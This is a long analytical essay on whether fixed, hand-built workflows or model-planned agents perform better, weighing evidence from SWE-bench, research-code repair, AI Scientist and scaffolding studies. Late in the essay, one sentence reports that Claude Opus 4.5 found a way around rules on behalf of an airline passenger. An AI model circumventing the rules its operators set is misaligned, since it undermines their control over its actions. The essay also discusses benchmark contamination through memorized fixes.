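Faulty tests of this kind fail workflows and agents alike, so they mostly hide differences between the two. If 82 of the 500 tasks are out of reach for both designs, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks becomes a lead of about 8 points overall. TDFlow is an exception because its model could read the tests and see that it needed a function called `get_annotation`. Han and colleagues attribute the drop from 94.3% to below 70% to the difficulty of writing good tests, and they chose Verified because its tasks were supposed to be solvable from the issue alone. OpenAI's audit suggests that some of the drop occurred because the human-written tests contained requirements that nobody could have worked out from the issue.

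Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. The projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized material. All three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to release notes that described the parameter the hidden tests required.

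Using the same model on both sides of a comparison removes only some of this problem. Finding the right file is a large part of the work in SWE-bench, and pipelines and loops differ most in how they do it. A model that remembers the fix can pick the file from a list of file names, so Agentless's first step would succeed more often than on a private project, and a loop would gain less from its freedom to search. Memory could therefore make the two designs look more alike than they are. Nobody has measured the size of this effect or whether it helps one design more than the other.

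Faulty tasks made less difference to the older results, when systems solved about a third of the tasks. Xia and colleagues removed 51 of Lite's 300 tasks because the issue contained the exact fix, suggested a wrong one or left out essential information. Agentless's score rose from 32.0% to 33.7%, and it stayed in ninth place. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, not many more than the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found to be faulty. At that level, a lead of ten tasks for either design may only mean that its model produced what the hidden tests required by chance or from memorized training data.

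## Where do fixed workflows fall short?

Agentless cannot go back and change its choice of files, and workflows in other fields have similar limits. A fixed workflow fails when the right next step depends on something its author could not know, when it has no branch for repairing an error, or when the number of steps varies widely between cases.

All of this could happen in the refund shop. Nobody could know that a particular customer's card had been closed. The payment service might send the money and then return an error that the developer has never seen. If the chain can only retry after an error, the customer gets two refunds. Another customer might write about an order that arrived in nine parcels over three weeks, but the chain looks up only one delivery date.

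Once a developer has seen such a problem, she can usually change the workflow to handle it, for example by adding a field for unusual remarks, a check on whether the payment went through, or a loop over the parcels. Problems are harder to handle when there are too many possibilities to list, or when each possibility appears only after an earlier step has produced its result. Some published workflow failures are of the easier kind, where the workflow lacked a tool or branch that somebody could have added.

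### When the next step depends on what the last one found

*Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (Moris and Orlando, 2026) describes a workflow that builds image-analysis models for medical competitions. Claude reads the literature and writes a development plan, writes the training code, and then proposes experiments one at a time, based on the results so far. A researcher starts each step in order, reviews the output and runs the experiments. On a task that involved classifying dividing cells, 30 experiments raised the validation score from 0.757 to 0.855. The resulting models placed sixth of 15 in two other competition tracks.

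The experiments overturned parts of the plan, most notably the choice of model architecture, and changing it brought the largest gains. A researcher would probably then read more about the architectures that were working. The workflow does its reading before its experiments, and Moris and Orlando acknowledge that it cannot return to the literature after an unexpected finding, add a stage or redesign itself. They did not compare it with an agent that could, so the effect of these limits on its results is unknown.

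Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, tried to measure what a fixed workflow misses. Their systems searched 50 NeurIPS 2024 papers for the datasets each one uses, which a paper may name in the abstract, the experiments, a table or an appendix. The fixed workflow extracted a limited amount of text from each paper, asked the model for a list of dataset names, and then made one call per dataset to fill in a record. Two agents did the same work but scored the result of each step and, if the score was low, could retry up to twice with more of the paper's text and notes from earlier papers. One agent scored its results by fixed rules, and the other also had the model write a diagnosis.

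| System | Dataset records | Papers with at least one record | Records with a link to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 158 | 42 | 19.0% |
| Agent with rule-based checks | 165 | 43 | 16.4% |
| Agent with checks and a written diagnosis | 168 | 43 | 18.5% |

The agents produced 4% to 6% more records than the workflow, but nobody had compiled a correct list of the datasets in these papers. The extra records may be real datasets or methods that the model mistook for datasets. The lists also differ more than their totals do. The workflow and the agent with the written diagnosis shared 138 records, while 20 appeared only in the workflow's output and 30 only in the agent's. Each system ran only once, with a small 7-billion-parameter model, so chance could account for much of this. A cap of five records per paper also limited the lead the agents could gain on papers with many datasets.

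A more basic problem is that both agents followed a fixed plan, and code controlled when they retried. They are closer to hand-built workflows with a retry branch than to model-planned agents. Zhang and colleagues also designed a version with 12 tools that picks its next tool based on what it has found in the document, but they report no results for it. The difference between 158 and 168 records is therefore evidence about adding checks and retries to a workflow, and we can learn little from it about letting a model plan.

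The recorded runs show that a retry branch can do little when the system lacks the right tool. While processing a paper on image generators, the model wrote that it had seen mostly a shortened abstract and introduction, and recommended checking the experiments section, which might name more datasets. It had no tool for fetching a particular section, so it continued with the text it had.

In another run, the system found no datasets in a paper on reinforcement learning theory. The checking rule treated the empty list as a failure, and the system tried twice more before giving up. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failed attempt at recovery. But judging by its title, the paper is a mathematical one about how much data an algorithm needs, and it may not use any datasets. If so, the first answer was correct, and the developer's rule didn't allow for papers without datasets.

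### Repairing research code

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, provide a more direct comparison, with one model on both sides and a known right answer for every case. Social scientists often publish the code behind their results, but much of it fails on other people's computers. Shah and colleagues took five published studies whose code, written in the statistical language R, still reproduced the original results. They then made 130 broken copies at three levels of difficulty:

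- Simple cases have errors such as a wrong file path, a missing software package or a typo.
- Intermediate cases need some understanding of the analysis, because they have missing variables, outdated packages or small gaps in the code.
- Structural cases have whole functions or blocks of code missing, or errors spread over several files.

Many of the harder cases also include errors from the easier levels. A repair counted as a success only if the code ran and its output matched the original results.

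In the workflow, software ran the script and gave the model the code and the error log. The model returned a corrected script, and the software ran it again, for up to five rounds. The fullest version of the prompt also contained the text of the published paper, the study's other scripts and detailed instructions. Two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, instead worked directly in the study's folder, where they could inspect and edit files and run the analysis any number of times within 20 minutes. The workflow and both agents used Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming.

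| Difficulty | Workflow with the fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The workflow scored 15 to 43 points lower than the agents, a wider gap than in most of the software repair comparisons. In Shah and colleagues' results, Claude Code led by 43 points on the simple cases and 28 on the structural ones. The agents did worse as the cases got harder, while the workflow did about equally well at every level. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that agents help most with complex failures.

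For simple errors such as a wrong file path, the workflow seems to have needed a list of the project's files more than freedom to plan. The agents could look in the folder to find the file, as a programmer would. The workflow's prompt contained no file list, so the model had to guess the path from the script and the error message. A developer could have added a step that lists the files before the first call.

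Other repairs would be harder to build into the workflow. It sent a script back to the model only if the script failed to run, so scripts that ran but produced the wrong numbers were not revised. The prompt also asked the model to correct one named script, an approach poorly suited to errors spread over several files. An agent can trace an error across files and edit whichever need changing. Shah and colleagues attribute the agents' success to this mix of exploring, editing and rerunning the code.

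The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the steps. The agents' prompt also contained a numbered procedure, which told them to write a plan, find the failing script, run it, locate the cause, make the smallest possible fix and run it again. The experiment therefore compares agents prompted to follow a procedure with a workflow that enforced one and had fewer tools. The budgets also differed, and the workflow's five rounds of correction may use far less computation than the agents' 20 minutes of work.

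Another weakness of the setup is that the correct outputs were in the agents' computing environment during the repair, with an instruction not to open them until the script ran. Shah and colleagues found from the logs that no agent had opened them early, but they concede that nothing but the instruction stopped the agents from doing so.

Judging by the percentages, the two sides also had different numbers of cases. On the simple cases, the workflow's 52.9% fits 18 successes out of 34, while Claude Code's 96.3% fits 26 out of 27. No single number of cases up to 130 gives both percentages. Shah and colleagues don't explain the difference. If Claude Code failed all seven missing cases, it would still have repaired 76% of the simple ones, far more than the workflow. Missing runs would matter more on the structural cases, where the leads are smaller.

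On the structural cases, OpenCode beat the workflow by 15 points and Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13, so the agent's design made almost as much difference as using an agent at all. The model also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 73.5% of the structural cases in the same workflow, slightly more than Qwen3-Coder did in OpenCode.

### When nobody knows how many steps a task needs

A fixed workflow can loop over nine parcels as easily as one, because each needs the same lookup. Research is harder to script in advance, because an answer may settle the question or raise new ones.

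Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents to search different parts of the topic in parallel. The lead agent then reads their findings and either creates more subagents or ends the search. A final step, the same for every query, adds the citations. The amount of work depends on the query. According to Anthropic's guidance to the lead agent, a simple factual question needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

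Anthropic concludes that "a linear, one-shot pipeline cannot handle these tasks", but it doesn't report testing one. Its main result is that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Both systems are model-planned agents, so the figure doesn't measure how much better an agent performs than a workflow. Anthropic also doesn't give either system's score.

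The multi-agent system probably also used more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens per question.

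Anthropic's example of this result would also suit a fixed workflow. The task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed with slow, one-at-a-time searches, while the multi-agent system divided the work and found the answers. A developer could have written a workflow in advance that lists the companies, looks up each board and merges the results. The case for run-time planning is stronger for a question such as why a product failed, where each finding affects where to look next.

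Models also misjudge how much work a question needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave subagents too brief an instruction to research a semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The model still plans each search, but Anthropic added human-written advice to its prompt, including rough guidance on how many subagents and tool calls to use.

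### The two AI Scientist systems

The AI Scientist is a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Its first version, now called v1, depends on human-written templates, while another version tries to do without them. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with several universities, gave v1 working code to start from, such as a program that trains a small language model. The system proposes variations on that code, plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If an experiment crashes, a coding agent has up to four attempts to repair it.

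This design works only where somebody has written a template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that each new topic required a new template, and that running experiments one after another often led to short-sighted research. In v2, the model writes the experimental code itself and explores several versions in parallel, developing the promising ones further and trying to debug the broken ones.

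People still set the main stages in v2 and their order. The system first builds a working prototype, then tunes its settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It moves on from the first two stages when it meets set criteria and from the last two when it runs out of computing budget. The versions differ in their starting material and in how much freedom the system has within each stage.

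For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers generated by v2 to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had selected the most promising results at each stage of the system's work. The team submitted no papers by v1, so the experiment can't show which version writes better papers.

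The developers address that question in a note on their code repository, which the blogger lovkush quotes in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*. They warn that v2 doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1, especially when a strong template is available. They say v1 has "high success rates" and v2 has "lower success rates", but the quoted passage gives no figures. In terms of the coverage model, v1 does well on the few topics its templates cover, while v2 covers many more but fails more often.

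lovkush also disputes that v2 is independent of human-written code. One of its prompts tells the model to propose ideas that can start from a codebase provided to it, and the examples in the repository contain general code for loading data and training a model. While admitting to only a quick reading of the system, lovkush concludes that v2 relies on more generic templates than v1. If that is right, the two versions differ in how specific the human contribution is, and neither works without one.

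Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built on v2 but went back to giving the system more to start from. They supplied a published paper and its code, and asked the system to improve on that paper's method. The work again goes through fixed stages, with a coding agent working inside them. An AI reviewer that scores papers from 1 to 10 gave Jr. AI Scientist's papers an average of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for v1 and 2.75 for v2.

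These scores fit the note's claim that a good starting point helps, but they are weak evidence for it. Miyai and colleagues selected the best papers their system generated, and they point out that other developers' published examples are often selected too. Their system also used a newer coding agent and revised its drafts using comments from other AI reviewers, which may have steered the drafts toward what such reviewers score highly. The half-point difference between v1 and v2 could easily be due to their developers' choice of which papers to publish.

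### Tasks that take many hours

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and cautioned that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. METR runs the models as agents, so these figures don't show how a hand-built workflow would do on the same tasks.

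The comparisons between workflows and agents described so far involve much shorter work. Shah and colleagues stopped their agents after 20 minutes, and most tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced developer less than an hour. These experiments don't test whether a workflow that matches an agent on such tasks would fall far behind on a task that takes a person two days.

There is some reason to expect the gap to grow as tasks get longer. Suppose a developer has provided for 98% of what can happen at each point where a task might take an unexpected turn. If these points are independent and the workflow can't recover from a surprise, it covers 90% of cases with five such points, 67% with 20 and 36% with 50. An agent would also fail more often on longer tasks, because its mistakes can accumulate, so the calculation doesn't give the size of the gap.

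This applies mainly to workflows that fix every small step. A developer who fixes only a few large stages has to anticipate fewer problems, because the model handles the rest within each stage. AI Scientist-v2 has this design and typically runs for several hours, sometimes more than 15, to produce one paper. Those are computing hours, so they can't be compared with METR's human hours, but they show that a workflow with fixed outer stages can run for a long time.

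## Do stronger models make hand-built steps unnecessary?

Developers often add a step because the model fails without it. The refund shop's fixed chain may reduce each email to a short form because the shop's first model lost track of order numbers in long messages. A later model may read the whole email without trouble. The form would then no longer help the shop, but it would still discard the customer's remark about her closed card.

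Some engineers who build agents argue from this experience that hand-built structure makes up for what a model cannot yet do, so it becomes less useful as models improve and eventually holds them back if left in place. Lance Martin (2025), an engineer who later joined Anthropic, takes this argument from a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI and applies it to software built on language models. Chung advised researchers to add the structure that current computing power and data require and to remove it later, because "these shortcuts will bottleneck further improvement".

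Both draw on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The soft reading is easier to defend, but it describes a pattern across decades of research, so the shop can't use it to decide when to delete its form.

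Even the history is open to dispute. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, the blogger dbreunig (2025) points out that Stockfish, the top chess program since 2020, combines clever search algorithms with a comparatively tiny neural network. Stockfish is only a partial counterexample, because it kept its search procedure but the network replaced human-made rules for judging positions.

### Martin's research assistant

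In 2023, Martin found agents frustrating because models called tools unreliably and could take in only a little text at once. In late 2024, he released a hand-built workflow for web research instead, and avoided tool calling to make it more reliable. One model call turned the user's request into a list of report sections. Other calls researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the workflow then joined them.

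Within months, models had become better at calling tools, and MCP, a shared standard for connecting tools to models, had spread. The workflow could not use either of these advances. It also divided every request into report sections, whether or not that suited the question, and the finished reports were sometimes disjointed.

Martin then moved to a system of several agents that planned the research themselves. The reports were still disjointed because each agent wrote its own section in parallel. He solved this by moving all the writing to a final step after the research. That version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research agents, which put it in the top ten at the time.

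Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so his account doesn't show how much each change helped. It also only partly supports the argument that stronger models make hand-built steps unnecessary. Avoiding tool calls compensated for a weakness that newer models no longer had. But he had chosen parallel writing for speed, and it made the reports worse with the newer models too. He fixed this with a better hand-built step, and the final system still follows an order he chose, with research first and writing last.

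### What engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI removed

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, Rajasekaran (2026) describes a similar process and names the models. The system builds a complete web application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner agent expands the request into a specification, a generator agent writes the code, and an evaluator agent clicks through the running application and reports faults. In the first version, the generator worked in "sprints" of one feature each, and every sprint had to pass the evaluator's tests.

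With Claude Opus 4.5, this system turned a request for a video game maker into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable. A single agent with the same model produced a game that did not respond to the player's input.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the application at the end of the build. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. Rajasekaran kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator still caught serious gaps, including a record button that captured no sound.

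In an earlier attempt, Rajasekaran removed much of the structure at once, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one component at a time, reasoning that each one "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

This account is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could work without sprints. It is weaker evidence that sprints had started to make the results worse, because the post reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints on the same request. The judgement of quality was also Rajasekaran's own.

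Anthropic's other main example is a workaround for a flaw in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in. Engineers periodically cleared the text and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 no longer had the flaw, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which Martin wrote after joining the company, calls the resets "dead weight". Rajasekaran's post and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cite the same case, so the three posts provide only one observation. Rajasekaran's system also kept a less drastic remedy, software that summarises the earlier conversation when it grows too long.

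The boldest wording about OpenAI comes from LinearB's description of its podcast episode *Scaffolding is coping not scaling, and other lessons from Codex* (2026), an interview with Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent. LinearB describes his team as "ruthlessly removing the harness" and tells developers who rely on complex scaffolding that "you aren't scaling you are coping". The wording may not be Sottiaux's.

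Two weeks later, his colleague Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) described a five-month project in which Codex wrote every line of a software product, including its tests and internal tools. Lopopolo sums up the division of labour as "Humans steer. Agents execute." Lopopolo's title describes building a harness as engineering work, which seems to conflict with a campaign to remove one. Both can be right if they mean different parts of the software.

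### Three meanings of "scaffolding"

The word "scaffolding" can cover tools and checks, knowledge of the procedure, or a fixed order of steps. Model progress affects each differently.

In the refund shop, a lookup that shows whether a card is open is a tool, and a test that the payment went through is a check. No model, however strong, can know the card's status without the lookup. A stronger model may also get more out of such additions. In a test of web research, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of how much summarising of its earlier work the software allowed, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% with the same setup. The blogger rickhigh reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, after OpenAI changed two API settings, neither of which fixed the order of the model's steps.

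Knowledge of the procedure includes the shop's $100 limit and its rule that gift refunds go to the person who paid. A stronger model might get the gift rule right without being told, since many shops have it, but it would still have to be told the limit.

The argument that stronger models make hand-built steps unnecessary is strongest for a fixed order of steps. A strong model with the same tools and rules may well choose an equally good order, and it can change that order when, for example, a card turns out to be closed. Testing this would require an experiment that varies only the order and repeats the comparison with weaker and stronger models.

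### Scaffolding helps a stronger model less, partly because it has less to fix

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how scaffolding affected two "target" models of different strength on 3,900 text puzzles from four benchmarks about what people know, believe or want. A "builder" model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, used 195 puzzles with their answers to write a program around a target. The program could contain better prompts, a separate route for each type of puzzle, checks on answer format, or code that solved puzzles without calling the target. The team ran this process 72 times. Five builders wrote programs for both targets, which allows a matched comparison.

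| Target model | Alone | Average with the five builders' scaffolds | With a human-designed scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 94.1% |

The scaffolds added 26 points to the score of GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, and 11 to that of Gemini, the stronger one. But Gemini had only 24 points left to gain, compared with 51 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the scaffolds recovered about half of the missing points for each model (51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini). The human-designed scaffold, which Qian had also helped to create, still added 18 points to Gemini's score.

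The results also give some support to the claim that structure can make a good model perform worse. The five builders lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, and each did so on at least one benchmark. On puzzles about nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person thinks), Gemini's average fell from 82% to 77%. No builder lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on any benchmark.

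Almost all of Gemini's overall gain came from BigToM, a benchmark of two-choice questions. Without a scaffold, both models had scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. Gemini scored 98% on a three-choice benchmark in the same test, so on BigToM it probably lacked knowledge of some convention more than the ability to reason about people. The best scaffolds worked out a rule for the BigToM questions and applied it in code. If the problem was a missing convention, these scaffolds supplied knowledge of the task that a stronger model might still lack.

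In the study, the eight best scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini repaired 83% of its errors on average and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. The best scaffold for Gemini repaired 772 errors, a little over three-quarters of the total judging by Gemini's scores on the four benchmarks, and introduced 63.

Qian and colleagues' baseline was a single direct call to the model, with no loop or tools, so none of this compares a workflow with an agent. An agent that could run code might have discovered the BigToM rule and written the same solver itself. Models wrote every scaffold except the human-designed one, and each scaffold changed the checks, the knowledge and the order of steps together.

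### Sensitivity to the scaffold does not reliably shrink

Starace publicly recorded a prediction before collecting any data: the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The experiment compared three scaffolds at two levels of difficulty:

- ReAct, the plain agent loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back for a revised plan.
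- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one detailed plan without tools and a fresh call then carries it out.

None of the three is a hand-built workflow for answering the questions. Code fixes the order of the roles in the two planning scaffolds, but the model writes the plan for each question during the run.

On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the Claude models got stronger, as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold there, so Starace rejected the prediction.

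That ranking depends on how failures are counted and which scaffolds are compared. If runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures rather than excluded, Opus's gap halves and Haiku's becomes the largest, at 20 points. The gaps for Sonnet and Opus depend on including ReAct, which used different tools. Comparing only the two planning scaffolds, which used identical tools, gives a different result.

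| Model (harder questions) | Gap between best and worst of three scaffolds | Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 points | +26.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 points | +1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.7 points | −10.9 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 points | −4.3 points |

With equal tools, the difference falls from 26 points to about 1 as Anthropic's models get stronger, which is consistent with the argument about model progress. Perhaps the stronger Claude models write a first plan that needs no revision. Gemini does not fit this pattern, since it did 11 points better with a single plan than with a rater that could send its work back. Only the differences for Haiku and Gemini are clearly larger than chance would produce.

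Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off to limit costs. A separate planning step may have replaced some of the thinking these models would otherwise do before acting, which would make the planning scaffolds look more useful than they are in ordinary use.

The next table shows what changed in each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Tools and checks | Knowledge of the procedure | Order of steps |
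|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's rebuilt assistant | Added tool calling | Not reported | Removed the fixed division into sections, kept writing last |
| Rajasekaran's application builder | Fewer evaluations | Added advice on building AI features | Removed sprints, kept planning first and a check after the build |
| Qian and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Fixed program compared with a single call |
| Starace, ReAct against the planning scaffolds | Different tools | No task-specific procedure in either | Free loop compared with fixed roles |
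| Starace, the two planning scaffolds | Same tools, but only one has a rater | No task-specific procedure in either | Revisable plan compared with a single plan |

None of the comparisons in the table varies only the order of steps. Schabert and Peters came closer with their step server, which somewhat lowered the three larger models' accuracy but not the small one's. However, the server also hid later steps from the model. Their result agrees with the argument, and so does o3-mini's score, which was much better in a tool loop than in Agentless. Even a comparison that varied only the order of steps would leave the cause uncertain. The result might come from newer models being trained inside agent loops, and a change in training could reverse it.

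### Reasons for fixed steps that do not depend on the model

Some reasons for fixing steps don't depend on the model's ability, including the one Daya and colleagues gave for banks. A stronger model may skip a required check less often, but that doesn't prove the check took place in a particular case. Code that enforces the check and records the result provides that proof with any model.

Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, though it urges developers to simplify their harnesses. It recommends separate tools for risky actions, so that the software can ask a user to confirm anything hard to reverse and can log each action for later replay. It also wants developers to keep reviewing which actions need their own tools. Claude Code has a mode in which a second Claude model judges whether a command is safe, which can reduce the need for separate tools. Anthropic advises using that mode only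 where users trust the general direction of the work, and says separate tools can still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions.

These requirements don't justify fixing the whole chain of steps. Code could block the refund tool until the identity check has run and let the agent order its other steps. The shop needs a fixed order only where the order itself matters to someone, such as when a manager must approve a plan before anyone acts on it.

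The need for predictable behaviour is a stronger reason to fix the whole sequence, because an agent with a list of blocked actions can still take any action not on the list. Better models may make an agent harder to predict. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the rules for the airline passenger, whom a weaker model might have refused. Fixed steps could therefore become more valuable as models improve for a manager who wants to know everything the system might do.

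Some tasks also require no planning. Raykar (2025) advises developers to make hand-built parts easy to remove, but would keep them permanently for jobs such as sorting records into categories or linking similar addresses. A stronger model might sort more accurately, but would still do it in a single step.

### What this supports for the models of late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken the ones measured. Qian and colleagues built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, neither of which was its maker's strongest model at the time. Starace tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, all without reasoning mode. Anthropic's accounts of removing structure concern Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Any conclusion about the strongest models of late 2026 is therefore an extrapolation.

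The best-supported claim is that a step written to work around a particular weakness can become useless with the next model. Developers who switch models should therefore retest old steps, preferably one at a time, since Rajasekaran's attempt to remove many at once failed. There is less evidence that leftover steps do harm, mainly Gemini's losses on puzzles it could already solve and the small losses in Schabert and Peters's experiment.

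The evidence does not support the broader claim that stronger models make hand-built steps unnecessary. Both rebuilt systems kept an overall order of steps chosen by a person, and Rajasekaran concludes that the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to harder tasks. A direct test would run one workflow and one agent, with the same tools and written rules, on several generations of a single company's models. If the claim is right, the agent's performance lead over the workflow should grow with each generation.

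## Can a model write the fixed workflow instead of a developer?

If a model wrote the workflow, the refund shop's staff could still read the program before it handled any customers, but they would not have to divide the task into steps themselves.

Such workflows also help to explain where the performance cost comes from. Let h be the success rate of the hand-built workflow, m that of a model-written workflow and a that of the agent. Then:

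a − h = (a − m) + (m − h)

a − m is the performance lost by fixing the steps in advance, and m − h is the performance lost by having a person write them. If m − h makes up most of the total loss, the shop could recover most of it by letting a model write its workflow, and would still have a program to read. If a − m does, the shop would need an agent.

### How a model designs a workflow

In most methods, a model proposes a workflow as a program, software runs it on practice cases, and the model revises it based on the scores. ADAS, which Hu, Lu and Clune released in 2024, gave the model an archive of earlier designs to build on. AFlow, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues released later that year, arranged the attempts in a tree, so the search could go back to an earlier version and revise it differently.

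The early results were mixed. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini's scores on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. AFlow's workflows averaged 82.3%, compared with 77.9% for a direct call to the model, but ADAS's designs averaged 75.5%.

AFlow's search method is still in use. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran 1,701 searches on 26 kinds of logic puzzle. GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows, and two smaller models solved the puzzles. Each workflow consisted of a file of code, which set the order of the model calls, and a file of prompts. One round of a search on Sudoku might go like this:

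1. Software picks one of the four best workflows so far, with better odds for higher scores. In the one it picks, three model calls solve the puzzle separately and a fourth combines their answers.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the code and its past scores, then proposes a change. It adds a fifth call that checks the combined answer against the original puzzle.
3. Software runs the new workflow on 20 Sudokus, and a program marks the solutions.
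4. The software records the score and the cost. If the new workflow did well, a later round may start from it.

A normal search returns the best workflow after 20 rounds and discards the rest. Cadet and colleagues kept all 28,568 working programs and looked for features associated with high scores. Workflows in which the model calls took turns adding to a shared document scored 13.5 points higher than those in which they debated. More specific prompts with placeholders for earlier results were associated with a gain of almost 12 points. The wording of the prompts seems to matter about as much as the arrangement of the steps, although workflows with one of these features may also have had others that raised their scores.

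Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the workflow in a stricter loop. Gemini also received a sample of failed cases, each with the wrong answer, the right answer and the workflow's calls. Software kept a revision only if it raised the score on the training cases, or left that score unchanged and did better on a separate evaluation set. Otherwise, the software restored the previous version and logged the failed idea so that Gemini would not propose it again.

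One of the tasks was to calculate medical scores from patient notes. Most of the accepted revisions for this task added formulas and scoring criteria to the tool descriptions, and the best version came after Gemini added a calculator. These changes supplied knowledge and a tool but left the order of the steps mostly unchanged.

SWIFT, Du and colleagues' method, skips the search for each new task. A model first reads the records of earlier searches on other tasks and extracts design rules, including rules for the format of each step's output. A single model call then writes a workflow for the new task, using those rules and examples of good workflows for other tasks. SWIFT's workflows averaged 85.3% on the five benchmarks, 3 points above the figure listed for AFlow.

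Du and colleagues attribute this to good workflows being similar. The searches kept arriving at workflows that sample several solutions and check them for mathematics, and at workflows that run the code and try again after an error for programming. Both resemble patterns that Anthropic recommended to developers in 2024, so a competent developer might have thought of most of what the models wrote for these benchmarks.

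### Model-written workflows against hand-built ones

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they had already built workflows by hand for the same tasks. The eight tasks were three kinds of puzzle from the MuSR collection, two planning problems, a test of basketball's rules on player contracts and trades, and two kinds of medical calculation.

Many of the "tools" in this study are model calls that each solve one subtask and work only from the text passed to them. Writing the tools is therefore part of dividing up the task. In some runs, a model also wrote the tools. It labelled each reasoning step in recorded runs, merged labels that meant the same thing, and made tools from up to five of the most common labels.

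The last column of the table averages the published scores for five of the eight tasks.

| System | Tools written by | All eight tasks | Five tasks that needed a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow | People | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| ReAct agent | People | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ReAct agent | Model | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Model-written workflow | People | 0.69 | 0.70 |
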